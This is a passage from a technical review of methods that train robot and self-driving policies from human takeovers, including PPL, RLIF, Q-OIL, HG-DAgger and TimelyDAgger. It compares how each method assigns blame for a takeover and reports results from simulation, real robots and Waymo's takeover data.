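PPL also needed less help on the first two tasks. On the whiteboard it used about 200 supervisor steps, compared with 2,300 for PVP. On the ring task, PPL, PVP and EIL used nearly the same amount.

Every method in the driving simulation used the same takeover rule, which suited PPL. A supervisor who acts on a forecast leaves mostly acceptable driving before each takeover, and that is where EIL searches for bad steps. Anticipatory takeovers therefore partly explain EIL's 11%, and EIL might have done better with a supervisor who waited for the error. The whiteboard result shows that this mismatch doesn't always hurt performance so much.

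Removing parts of PPL shows where the gain came from. These runs all used the simulated driving supervisor:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Copying the supervisor's real actions only | 42% |
| Copying the supervisor's action in the predicted states too, without comparing it with the policy's | 36% |
| Preferences only | 4% |

In the predicted states, the policy improves when it learns that the supervisor's action is better than its own, but not when it copies that action outright. The supervisor's action therefore seems to be a poor choice in those states, though still useful for comparison. The last row also shows that the preferences can't replace real demonstrations.

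None of these experiments counted how many takeovers were necessary. Since the experiments ran in a simulator, the researchers could have let the policy continue from some of the takeover states to see whether it would have crashed. They also assumed that the supervisor always knows the best action and performs it accurately.

### Errors the policy has yet to begin

PPL's forecast repeats the policy's current action, so it can't predict an error the policy has yet to make. At step 15 in the van example, the policy is steering correctly. If that steering would keep the car in its lane, the forecast up to step 25 shows a safe path in both episodes, even though the policy will start to steer wrongly at step 20 of the first.

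For a long time afterwards, the forecast still shows the car on the road. If the screen updates every 10 steps, the forecast at step 45 runs only to step 55, when the car is still on the road. The next forecast, at step 55, shows the car leaving the road at step 60, but the last chance to prevent this was at step 50. To take over in time, a supervisor would have to notice the drift directly, which is possible from step 30. A 15-step forecast made at step 45 would have shown the failure.

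Longer forecasts have their own drawback, because they assume the policy will repeat one action, which it rarely does for long. Suppose the car is heading straight for the van at step 15 and the policy is about to steer round it. Repeating "straight ahead" predicts a crash in both episodes, and a supervisor who trusts the screen will take over in both. The forecast itself then causes needless takeovers. Cai and colleagues also tested a simpler predictor that treats all other traffic as stationary. At 36 km/h, a car covers 10 metres in one second, so this predictor would show a crash with any car less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane, even one moving at the same speed. It still did almost as well in training, with 78% success compared with 81%.

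The researchers also added random noise to the predicted states. PPL still outperformed the other methods with noise of up to 25% of the state's size on driving and wiping, and up to 12.5% on the ring task. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, but a forecast that goes straight on at every bend is wrong in the same way each time, so its errors don't cancel out.

Even so, PPL can detect the fault at step 20 after a takeover at step 15, because it keeps querying the policy for its action while the supervisor drives. In the first episode, half of the 50 preferences would compare the policy's wrong steering with the supervisor's. Like the similar comparison used as a timing cue, this works only if the supervisor keeps control past the point where the error begins and stays close to the path the policy would have taken.

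### Simulating the rest of the drive

A more direct approach is to let the policy's own software continue driving in simulation from the moment of takeover, as Waymo's engineers did for the 2019 takeovers. Schwall and colleagues used the original software version because Waymo had already improved the latest one with lessons from the same takeovers, so it could have given misleading results. Assigning blame also requires the original version, since the question is what the policy that was driving would have done next.

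The cars had 20 real contacts with other road users or objects, including any in the 65,000 miles driven with no operator in the car, and simulation added 27 that operators had prevented. In two of the 20, the car was hit even though the operator had taken over. Both collisions were moderately worse when simulated without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues count the simulated outcomes instead, which gives the published totals of 18 real and 29 simulated.

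The engineers expected no injury in 16 of the 29 simulated contacts. The other 13 carried at least a 10% chance of a minor injury, and five of those were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles.

A simulated crash shows that the car was heading for a collision, but not that the policy had made a mistake. Fourteen of the 29 simulated crashes were collisions with a turning or crossing vehicle, and in ten of those the other driver failed to give way. In the other four, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right with its signal on when someone tried to pass on the right. To decide what to mark as bad, researchers would also have to change the policy's actions in the simulation and find the earliest correction that prevents the crash, as in the definition of a decisive error. In the first van episode, that correction would be at step 20. In the second, the simulated drive would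 end safely, so there would be no action to blame.

Waymo later published a larger count in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), which describes 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers by test drivers. In all of them, the Waymo car had to respond to someone else's behaviour. The engineers found that their library of test scenarios didn't cover 106 of these situations (25%), 46 of which involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unfamiliar ways. Takeovers followed by simulation therefore uncovered dangers that the planned tests had missed. Without the mileage or the total number of takeovers, we can't tell whether failures had become more or less common since 2019.

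### When simulated road users behave too well

Whether a simulated drive ends in a crash often depends on what other road users would have done. In Waymo's 2019 method, another road user reacts after a modelled response time, within the limits of human braking and steering. The model gives a single response to each situation, though real drivers vary. Suppose 70% of drivers would have braked in time behind a slowing car. A simulation using a typical driver would show no contact every time, even though ten such takeovers would have prevented three collisions on average. Schwall and colleagues suggest using probabilities instead, which would let a learner give each of these takeovers a weight of 0.3.

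The engineers used this model only when the simulated car overlapped with someone's recorded path, so it could remove a contact from the list but never add one. For example, a cyclist might have swerved into the simulated car when it braked where the real one hadn't. If the cyclist's recorded path didn't overlap with the simulated car, the engineers would never simulate that swerve.

One of the five airbag-level cases depends entirely on an assumption about another driver. Late at night, a car driving on the wrong side of the road came towards the Waymo vehicle. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The engineers assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not have reacted. If they had simulated an alert driver, the same takeover might have looked unnecessary.

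A simulation can miss nearly all the danger if its drivers are too cautious. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), researchers copied a simulated two-car scene, made the leading car brake in the copy and let the following car respond. A widely used driver model with its standard settings produced no collisions because it keeps such a large gap. The simulation resembled real traffic only when the settings ranged from timid to aggressive. A learner that relied on the standard driver would classify every takeover in such a situation as needless.

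### When the simulated policy differs from the real one

The simulation also has to reproduce the policy's behavior. A car's software reacts to what its sensors detect, and after a takeover the sensors record the supervisor's route. If the supervisor swings wide of the van, the cameras record it from a place the policy would never have reached. In announcing its new simulator, the Waymo World Model, Waymo (2026) explains that methods that rebuild a scene from recordings fail when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because parts of the scene are missing. The new system generates the missing camera and laser-scanner data. The announcement gives no figures on how often the software makes the same decisions with generated data as with real data.

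Waymo did make such a comparison for its earlier simulator. Before each launch of driverless service, engineers ran about 70 scenarios both in simulation and on a test track, using soft dummies that the car could hit safely. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* sets two requirements. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with the real one or ahead of it. This bias towards collisions makes sense for judging whether a car is ready for the road. In a system that learns from takeovers, it makes needless takeovers look justified, so the system would mark harmless precursors as bad more often.

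A simulator that learns from driving logs tends to err in the opposite direction. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines programs that take a camera image and a planned path and generate video of what will happen next. Their training data contain few dangerous situations that end badly, because people resolved most conflicts before anyone crashed, sometimes by taking over from the policy. If researchers used such a program to judge takeovers, the supervisors' past success in preventing crashes would make their later takeovers look needless.

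The study tested two such programs, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. When the generated videos started half a second before the collision, Vista's showed a crash in 9% of cases and GEM's in 12%. Most often, the simulated car departed from its assigned path, for example by slowing down or stopping. In other videos, the gap to the vehicle ahead never closed, or the other vehicle changed course or vanished. The researchers then trained their own program on a roughly equal mix of routine driving and accident footage, and its videos showed the crash in 86% of cases. It also produced more false alarms, showing a collision in 8% of 50 safe clips from the same dashcam collection, compared with 2% for the other two. No program exceeded 1% on ordinary driving data.

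The same difference appeared in six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart. The researchers used each program to choose between driving on and braking. After the dummy began to cross, Vista led to the right choice in 30% of the frames and the new program in all of them. Before the crossing, Vista led to no mistakes, while the new program led to braking too early in 3 of 30 frames, each time just before the dummy moved.

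To see what these error rates would mean for blame, take the 235 takeovers from the invented example and blame only those for which the program predicts a crash:

| Takeovers to blame | Number blamed | Of these, prevented a failure | Useful takeovers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 235 | 45 (19%) | 0 |
| Those where Vista shows a crash | 8 | 4 (about half) | 41 |
| Those where the new program shows a crash | 54 | 39 (72%) | 6 |

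The new program would greatly improve the labels in this example, but only because failures are fairly common in it. At Waymo, fewer than 0.1% of takeovers led to simulated contact, so the 29 contacts must have come from at least 29,000 takeovers. A false-alarm rate of 8% would add more than 2,300 false alarms to those 29 contacts, and even a rate of 1% would add about 290.

The rates in the table also come from predictions made half a second before impact. The two older programs missed even more crashes when they predicted 2 seconds ahead, and the first supervisor takes over at the van 4.5 seconds before the car would leave the road.

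## Using the takeover as a penalty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner can receive a penalty at each takeover, and its value function estimates which earlier actions made the takeover likely. This avoids guessing the delay, which a fixed window requires, and doesn't need the good simulator that a simulated continuation depends on. The simplest version is RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), a 2023 method that Luo and colleagues designed for supervisors who can recognise a mistake but may not correct it well.

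### How the penalty moves backward

RLIF repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts, and the supervisor takes over at will, for a few steps at a time.
2. The step just before each takeover gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0, including the supervisor's own.
3. All the steps go into one growing dataset, which may begin with a few demonstrations.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the whole dataset.

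There is no reward for completing the task. Earlier steps get their share of the blame through the value update. For each recorded step, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for that step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. Each update therefore passes most of the penalty back by one step.

Take the supervisor who takes over from the drifting car at step 48, and assume nothing else goes wrong afterwards. The −1 belongs to the action at step 47. As long as the policy keeps drifting in the same way, the value at an earlier step t is −γ^(47 − t):

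| Step | What the car is doing | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | Last step before the takeover | −1 | −1 |
| 35 | Visibly off its path | −0.89 | −0.28 |
| 20 | First wrong action | −0.76 | −0.06 |
| 10 | Steering correctly | −0.69 | −0.02 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, which Luo and colleagues used, the penalty reaches the start of the drift at step 20. But it also reaches step 10, where the car is steering correctly, and makes that step look almost as bad. With 0.9, hardly any of the penalty reaches either step. Lowering the discount factor is like shortening a blame window. No setting separates step 10 from step 20, because the values change smoothly with distance from the takeover.

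### When the learner knows a safe action

The values in the table hold only while the policy keeps drifting. Suppose the learner finds that correct steering from step 20 takes the car past the van without a takeover. That action has a value of 0, so the policy switches to it, and the value of step 20 rises from −0.76 to 0. The target for step 19 then becomes 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, and the same update repeats back to step 10, so the values of the harmless steps also rise to 0 without anyone relabelling them.

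In the same way, if the car could still steer back at step 40 soon enough to keep this supervisor from acting, drifting from step 20 to step 39 has a value of 0 once the policy has learned to make that recovery. Only actions that make a takeover unavoidable keep negative values. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, prove a general version of this, assuming that some policy can avoid takeovers. An action that causes no immediate takeover is still ruled out if it leads to states where a takeover is certain. Among the remaining policies, RLIF does not favor those that do the task well.

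RLIF therefore finds the action that makes a takeover unavoidable, which may not be the action that makes failure unavoidable. The car's point of no return is step 50 with every supervisor, but the action that makes a takeover unavoidable comes before step 15 with the first supervisor, before step 35 with the second and before step 48 with the third.

All this assumes that the learner has discovered the safe action. The log of the takeover at step 48 doesn't show a safe action for step 20, because the supervisor starts steering 28 steps later. The learner has to find that action in a demonstration or another drive, or by trying different steering itself. Until then, the correct steps before the drift keep their low values, and a neural network may also assign low values to other roads with parked vans.

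### Early, late and missing takeovers

When the first supervisor takes over at step 15, the −1 goes to step 14, where the car was steering correctly. The policy can avoid this takeover only by avoiding whatever alarmed the supervisor, for example by swinging wide or stopping well short of the van. This can happen even if only some supervisors are nervous. If one in three takes over near every parked van and the others never do, driving past normally brings an average penalty of a third of a point and stopping short brings none, so RLIF will teach the policy to stop.

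Pronovost and colleagues describe a simulated lander whose supervisor intervenes when it descends too fast near the ground. The policy trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Their method, RIFT, also penalises departures from the starting policy. This penalty would help at the van if the starting policy drives past vans normally. But if the starting policy also drifts, RIFT will preserve the drift wherever no takeover penalises it.

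A late supervisor creates the opposite problem, since a policy that drifts and recovers just before the supervisor would take over gets no penalty. A failure that nobody prevents also gets no penalty. If the supervisor looks away and the car leaves the road at step 60, every step of that drive has a reward of 0, so the crash scores better under RLIF than the rescue at step 48.

The remedy is to log failures separately. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, and Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, do this for robot arms, and *ROVE* does it for humanoids. All three also reward success or penalise slowness:

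| Method | Takeover | Failure | Success | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GAINS (simulation) | −1 | −1 for a safety violation | +10 | 0 |
| Res-HIL | −0.018, −0.03 and −0.05 on the last three steps | −2 | +10 | 0 |
| *ROVE* | −500, after the operator has adapted | −500 | 0 | −1 |

With the GAINS rewards, a one-in-three chance of a takeover lowers the expected reward by 0.33, while success adds 10, so stopping short of the van no longer increases the total reward. Swinging wide might increase it, because the car avoids takeovers and still arrives. On real robots, GAINS also subtracts 0.05 for each ordinary step. A detour of seven extra steps would then subtract 0.35, slightly more than the expected penalty for the takeovers it avoids.

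Res-HIL's penalty for a takeover adds up to only about 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success, and applies only to the first two takeovers in an attempt. It still made a difference when Iavorskaia and colleagues trained a robot arm to put a peg in a hole. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes, while a version without the penalties was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. They made this comparison only on their easiest task.

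### RLIF's results with good and random timing

For their simulated experiments, Luo and colleagues gave the supervisor two separate skills, judging when to take over and acting well afterwards. A reference value function Q_ref supplied the judgement:

- If Q_ref rates the supervisor's action better than the policy's by more than a tolerance δ, the supervisor takes over with probability β, typically 0.95.
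- Otherwise, the supervisor takes over with probability 1 − β.

The experiments compared these value-based takeovers with takeovers at random moments. The table gives success rates for the pen task, in which a robot hand turns a pen to a target angle, and scores for the two simulated walking figures, where 100 matches a reference expert. HG-DAgger only copies the corrections.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
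|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With well-timed takeovers, the policy could become far better than the person correcting it. Random timing removed most of that advantage on the pen task and for the weak walker supervisor, but much less of it for the hopper. One possible reason is that training began with 10 to 50 expert demonstrations, all with a reward of 0. Only the policy's own actions were ever penalised, which would push the policy towards the demonstrations even when the takeovers were randomly timed.

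Luo and colleagues also worsened the supervisor's judgement of when to step in, which affected RLIF's score more than how well the supervisor walked. With the weakest walker supervisor, RLIF scored 103 when the reference value function came from excellent data, 67 when it came from mediocre data and 34 when it came from poor data. With an expert supervisor, poor judgement lowered the score from 109 to 79, though that last result varied widely between runs.

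A person then supervised a real robot arm on two tasks. After six rounds over 20 minutes, the arm could fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test attempts. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds. The operator took over by touching a 3D mouse whenever the policy seemed to be doing badly. Each attempt lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds, so a takeover could never come long after the mistake. Over that span, a discount factor of 0.99 preserves at least 61% of the penalty. A slow drift on a long road would be a harder test because the takeover could come much later.

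### What the performance bound assumes about timing

Luo and colleagues prove that RLIF's policy can't be much worse than the better of two others, the supervisor's own policy and the reference policy behind the supervisor's judgement:

V\* − V(RLIF) ≤ min(V\* − V(reference), V\* − V(supervisor)) + δε/(1 − γ)

V\* is the value of the best possible policy, and ε measures how often the trained policy chooses differently from the other two. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, no policy's value can exceed 100. If δ is 1 and the policies disagree in 10% of states, the last term is 10.

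The proof uses the simulated supervisor's rule for any β above one half. The rule depends only on the current state and the policy's current action. The supervisor has no reaction time and doesn't wait to see whether the robot recovers. The rule therefore excludes takeovers based on the last three seconds of drifting or on a mistaken forecast. At the van, the second supervisor has almost no reason under this rule to take over at step 35, because a good driver could still correct the drift.

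Evidence from 2026 suggests that people don't follow this rule. In the human study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, takeovers followed stalled progress more than bad individual actions. The GAINS study by Zhang and colleagues tested consistency directly. Two operators watched 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 different tasks. They watched each video five times and marked when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the takeovers differed in timing by over 10 frames, a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, which is 33 steps at the speed of the van example. RLIF would have put the −1 on a different action each time. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the operators could anticipate the failure from the second viewing on.

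The bound therefore doesn't cover human supervisors, but a penalty based on their timing can still be useful. In a simulated task where a robot arm arranges boxes, people decided when to take over and a program supplied the corrections. RLIF succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 27% for HIL-SERL, which learns from the corrections but doesn't penalise takeovers, and 94% for GAINS. RLIF did poorly at inserting a USB plug with a real arm. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the operator reacted late because the plug was partly hidden, but they didn't test this.

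GAINS deals with inconsistent timing by predicting a range of possible returns for each action, where RLIF predicts only the average. During training, it samples several actions and carries out the one with the best average over roughly the worst 70% of its predicted outcomes. If driving past the van brings a −1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, its ordinary average is −0.33 and its pessimistic average is −0.48. The robot therefore keeps further away from anything that alarms even some of its supervisors. In the box task, removing this caution lowered success by 13 points and led to an average of 28 more safety violations during training. But the task had no harmless precursor like the parked van, so it didn't test whether the caution also leads to needless avoidance.

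### Rewarding the correction instead

RLIF penalises what happens before a takeover, which is the part of the log where the timing is hardest to interpret. Q-OIL, the algorithm that Teegavarapu and colleagues introduced alongside their human study, rewards what happens afterwards. The log shows when the supervisor was in control, so Q-OIL doesn't need to estimate the delay. It does need a task reward, usually 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It has two value functions, or critics:

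1. The policy acts, and the supervisor takes over at will. Each step under the supervisor's control earns a bonus b, which the system stores separately from the task reward.
2. The *task critic* learns from the task reward alone. Its target is r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′).
3. The *optimistic critic* adds the bonus. Its target is r + bonus + γ × Q_task(s′, a′).
4. The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly. It also copies the corrections, with a small weight of about 0.1.

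In the last term of step 3, the optimistic critic takes its estimate of future value from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. The bonus therefore raises the rating of a corrective action but not the ratings of the actions that led up to the takeover.

Suppose Q-OIL had only one critic. At the van, the third supervisor takes over at step 48 and drives for 20 steps, each of which earns a bonus of 0.025. If the policy learned to act as the supervisor did, those bonuses would be worth about 0.46 at step 48. The value update would carry them backward just as it carries RLIF's penalty, raising the value of the first wrong action, at step 20, by about 0.34. The policy would learn to drift because drifting leads to a correction. With a bonus of 0.5, the 20 steps would be worth 9.1, about nine times the reward for completing the task.

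The researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated tasks. Success was stable across this range with two critics, but with one critic it fell as the bonus rose. In a small grid world, the single critic overrated every square the learner had visited, and the policy got stuck before reaching the goal.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus's influence fades by itself, because a better policy needs fewer corrections and so corrections become a smaller share of the data. Old corrections keep their bonus, though, so its influence fades only as fast as new data accumulates.

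Q-OIL had the highest success of the six algorithms compared under human supervision. RLIF failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps, depending on the task. HIL (a version of HIL-SERL) has no takeover penalty and also failed, so badly timed penalties may not have been RLIF's main problem. On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

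The clearest test of the bonus used a two-armed robot with a large pretrained policy. It compared Q-OIL with BC+RL, which combines reinforcement learning with copying the corrections but gives no bonus.

| Task | Measure | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack pocket | Completed | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| | Training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans into a beaker | Completed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
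| | Training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The difference on the backpack task is far too large to be chance. The difference on the coffee task could be (p = 0.18).

Q-OIL only partly solves the timing problem at the van. If the first supervisor swings wide at step 15, the swing earns the bonus, which encourages the policy to swing wide around parked vans. After the takeover at step 48, the bonus helps the policy learn to recover. But once the policy can recover reliably, drifting and recovering earns almost the same task reward as steering correctly throughout, so training does little to correct the first mistake at step 20. RLIF has the same weakness when the car can steer back before the supervisor acts.

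### Predicting takeovers and planning around them

An older method learns to predict takeovers and uses a planner to choose actions. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements. A person followed with a remote control and took over if the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to do either.

LaND's neural network receives the current camera image and a sequence of H planned steering actions. For each action in the sequence, it predicts the probability that the person will have taken over by then. The planner looks for the sequence with the lowest cost:

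cost = sum of the predicted probabilities + α × squared deviation from the desired heading

The robot carries out the first action in its plan and then plans again. The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to 0, and its only aim was to avoid takeovers.

Takeovers are rare, so the training examples are sampled so that half of them end in one. If a takeover comes before the end of a sequence, the system fills the remaining steps with random actions and labels them all as under human control. An imminent takeover therefore gets a larger penalty than a distant one. Suppose the planner looks 10 steps ahead at the van and predicts perfectly. The penalty for continuing to drift is 0 until step 39, when the takeover at step 48 comes into range and the penalty becomes 1. By step 44, it is 6. The penalty for steering back is 0, so the car would do that at step 39 if there was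 still time to reassure the supervisor. Like a window of H steps, this method leaves the early drift unpenalized, but it penalizes a sequence of actions rather than the scene. The planner can therefore drive past a van if doing so rarely leads to a takeover, though with the first supervisor it would learn to keep away.

The training data covered 17.4 km and 1,926 takeovers, or one every 9 metres. Kahn and colleagues then tested three methods on 2.3 km of new pavement:

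| Method | Average distance before a takeover |
|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 m |
| Behavioural cloning, without the last 2 m before each takeover | 13.4 m |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for each takeover | 2.0 m |

The last method uses nearly the same reward as RLIF, but its failure is weak evidence about that reward. Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild the method without its original code, and their version learned from a fixed dataset, while RLIF lets each new policy act and collects the takeovers that follow. In a further test, LaND drove 1.3 km of new pavement, trained on the resulting data and drove the same route again. The average distance rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, so LaND could learn from takeovers during its own driving, at least on a route it had already seen.

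Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, also predict takeovers, but only one step ahead. Their system, WHIRL, controls a robot hand with 16 joints. It lowers an action's score by 0.4 times the predicted probability that a takeover will follow, and uses this score to adjust the policy directly. They keep the prediction out of the value function because, they argue, value updates would spread the operator's habits to earlier steps, and the robot might avoid even harmless movements through empty space. They want to prevent errors like the value of −0.69 at step 10 in the van example.

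Over five tasks, WHIRL succeeded in 122 of 130 attempts. A similar system that also learned from takeovers but had no predictive model succeeded in 93. Part of the gain came from other predictions, such as whether the attempt was about to end. When the researchers set the takeover weight to zero on two tasks, the robot took longer to reach the point where it rarely needed help. They argued against putting the takeover prediction in the reward, but didn't test a version that did.

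Looking only one step ahead avoids penalizing the harmless steps, but the prediction then can't help at step 20 of the drift, when no takeover is near. The policy would have to learn from the task reward to correct that mistake. A single operator supervised all the training and was told to take over only when the robot was about to leave its workspace or drop the object. Yin and colleagues warn that the system might need recalibrating for a much more or less cautious operator.

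## Copying the supervisor's corrections

A learner doesn't have to decide which earlier states were bad if it ignores everything before the takeover and copies what the supervisor did afterwards. The log records exactly which steps the supervisor controlled, so this method can't mark a harmless earlier state as bad. The timing of the takeover still matters because it determines which states the supervisor's demonstrations cover.

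Suppose each supervisor at the van drives for 30 steps. The takeover at step 15 gives five steps that the policy would have got right, then correct steering from step 20, where the policy's fault begins. The takeover at step 35 shows how to return from a drift, and the one at step 48 shows an emergency manoeuvre. The first supervisor's log was useless for a blame window, but here it is the only one that contains the missing skill. In the second episode, though, the same takeover gives 30 steps of driving that the policy could already do.

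### What HG-DAgger records

HG-DAgger, the method introduced by Kelly and colleagues, keeps only the steps in which the supervisor is driving. The data from round i are

Dᵢ = {(oₜ, aₜ) : the supervisor is in control at step t}

where oₜ is what the policy observes and aₜ is what the supervisor does. The method adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains the policy by behavioural cloning.

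Kelly and colleagues trained policies to weave a car between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. They began with 10,000 actions from ordinary demonstrations and added about 2,000 corrective actions in each of five rounds. They then tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles, over 5,000 recorded steps each. The HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the behavioural cloning policy collided once and left the road six times. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are too small to rank the methods reliably.

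HG-DAgger uses the moment of takeover only to estimate where the finished policy is safe. The policy is a group of neural networks, and its uncertainty is measured by how much their outputs differ. The safety threshold is the average uncertainty at the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, drives that started below the threshold had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre as drives that started above it. A supervisor who habitually acts late would probably make this threshold too high. Kelly and colleagues advise against using the method where people cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

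### Learning the recovery but not how to avoid needing it

Spencer and colleagues give a small counterexample to copying corrections alone. The policy starts in state s₀, where going left leads to s₁ and going right avoids it. The supervisor considers s₁ unacceptable and always takes over there, going left to recover. Suppose the policy initially goes left at s₀:

1. At s₀ the policy goes left. The supervisor hasn't taken over yet, so HG-DAgger records nothing.
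2. At s₁ the supervisor takes over and goes left. HG-DAgger records one example: at s₁, go left.
3. The policy learns this example perfectly, so its training loss is zero.
4. The next run starts at s₀. The data contain no example for that state, so the policy may go left again, and the supervisor has to take over again.

Spencer and colleagues compare all four possible policies, with a penalty of 1 for each bad state or wrongly copied correction:

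| Choice at s₀ | Choice at s₁ | Penalty for bad states | Penalty for wrong corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

The last policy would make the wrong choice at s₁ but never reaches that state. HG-DAgger uses only the final column, where three policies tie at zero. EIL adds the two columns, so it ranks both policies that go right at s₀ above both that go left.

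This calculation assumes that EIL has already correctly identified the bad steps. In practice, its blame window would have to reach back to s₀ to do so. EIL's costs don't include future costs, so a window that covered only s₁ would leave "go left at s₀" among the good-enough steps.

Ordinary demonstrations could also break the tie, and HG-DAgger normally starts with some. The problem remains if the policy goes wrong at s₀ despite them, for example because it doesn't recognise the scene. More rounds would then add examples of recovering from s₁ but none of avoiding it. In the van example, s₀ is step 20 and s₁ is the drifting car. This lack of examples may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues' simulated walking figure earned about 20% less reward when the corrections it copied were highly delayed, even though it copied the same quantity.

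### The same budget at different takeover times

In TimelyDAgger, Zhao and colleagues measured how much the timing of a takeover matters when the amount of correction stays the same. They used robot policies built on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each policy first learned a task under narrow conditions. The researchers then changed the position, orientation or type of an object, so they knew which part of the task the policy was missing. After each takeover, an expert finished the attempt, and the policy trained on the successful corrections and its original demonstrations.

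In the most direct test, a robot had to open a drawer, grasp an object and place it. The researchers changed the object's orientation, so the policy had trouble only with the grasp. They collected one set of corrections for each of six fixed takeover steps and trained a separate copy of the policy on each set, with the same number of expert actions and training settings. Success rose from 42% with immediate takeover to 78% with takeover at step 80.

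An immediate takeover is a full demonstration, and part of it shows the robot opening the drawer, which the policy could already do. Early takeovers also use up the budget faster. If a full attempt takes 200 actions, a budget of 6,000 expert actions covers 30 attempts when the expert takes over immediately and 50 when the expert starts at step 80.

Step 80 suited this task, and a different task would need a different step. TimelyDAgger's timing may also have room for improvement. It reached 66% in a separate comparison on the drawer task with a changed object orientation, though the two tests may have used different budgets.

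### Measuring how much of a correction is useful

Zhao and colleagues measure the quality of corrections with the target-aligned supervision ratio (TASR):

TASR = expert actions that show the missing skill / all expert actions kept for training

To calculate the fraction, a person marks the part of a successful reference run that the changed condition affects. A program then matches each correction to the reference. An action counts towards the numerator if it falls within the marked part and the robot's state is close enough to the reference.

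Suppose a run takes 200 steps and the missing skill covers steps 80 to 119. A takeover at the start has a TASR of 40/200, or 20%. A takeover at step 80 has a TASR of 40/120, or 33%. If the expert takes over at step 100, spends 20 steps undoing an error and then continues the task from step 100, the ratio is 20/120, or 17%. Early takeovers lower the ratio because they add behaviour the system already knows, while late ones lower it because recovery replaces part of the missing skill.

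The main comparison covered 15 combinations of task and VLA. Each method had the same budget of expert actions within a combination. The table gives averages over all 15:

| When the expert takes control | TASR | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| From the start (full demonstrations) | 37% | 49% |
| After a defined failure (stand-in for HG-DAgger) | 34% | 47% |
| When the policy's training loss is high (Diff-DAgger) | 38% | 52% |
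| TimelyDAgger | 53% | 70% |

TimelyDAgger had the highest TASR in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the highest success also in 13. The study's clearest evidence against late takeovers is that corrections that began after a failure led to lower success than full demonstrations in 12 combinations.

No person took part in these simulated experiments. An oracle, a program written for each task, supplied the corrections, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that it could finish the task from every takeover state they tested. A failure-triggered rule replaced the human decision to take over, so the second row represents a supervisor who always waits for a defined failure. The human studies of stalled robots and predicted collisions found that real supervisors often act sooner, so their corrections might be more useful, though they might also be less skilful than the oracle's.

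Within each combination, methods with a higher TASR tended to have higher success, with an average rank correlation of 0.72. But each correlation was calculated from only four methods, and a much higher TASR sometimes came with only slightly higher success. On one task, TimelyDAgger had a TASR of 92% and a success rate of 52%, while full demonstrations had a TASR of 49% and a success rate of 48%. Calculating TASR also requires knowing which skill is missing. The researchers knew because they had created the gap, but someone studying an ordinary takeover log is usually trying to find that out.

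They also tested a real robot that had to pick up a cable, pass it between its grippers and insert the connector into a board. When they moved the board to two new positions, TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate at both. Human-triggered takeovers came second and full demonstrations third, the reverse of their average order in simulation. The results come from "selected sequences" of 30 consecutive trials per method, so they are weaker evidence than a full set of trials.

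### When the supervisor keeps control too long

A correction can also end too late. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, argue that if the operator keeps driving after the robot has recovered, the extra steps dilute the training data with behaviour the policy already has. If a recovery takes 60 steps and the operator continues for another 20, a quarter of the correction is redundant.

Their system decides both when to take control from the policy and when to give it back. It compares the camera images and the policy's planned movements with those from successful runs. Control passes to the operator after two poor matches in a row and returns to the policy after two good ones. On seven tasks with a real two-armed robot, Tang and Zhi compared this with an operator who chose both moments:

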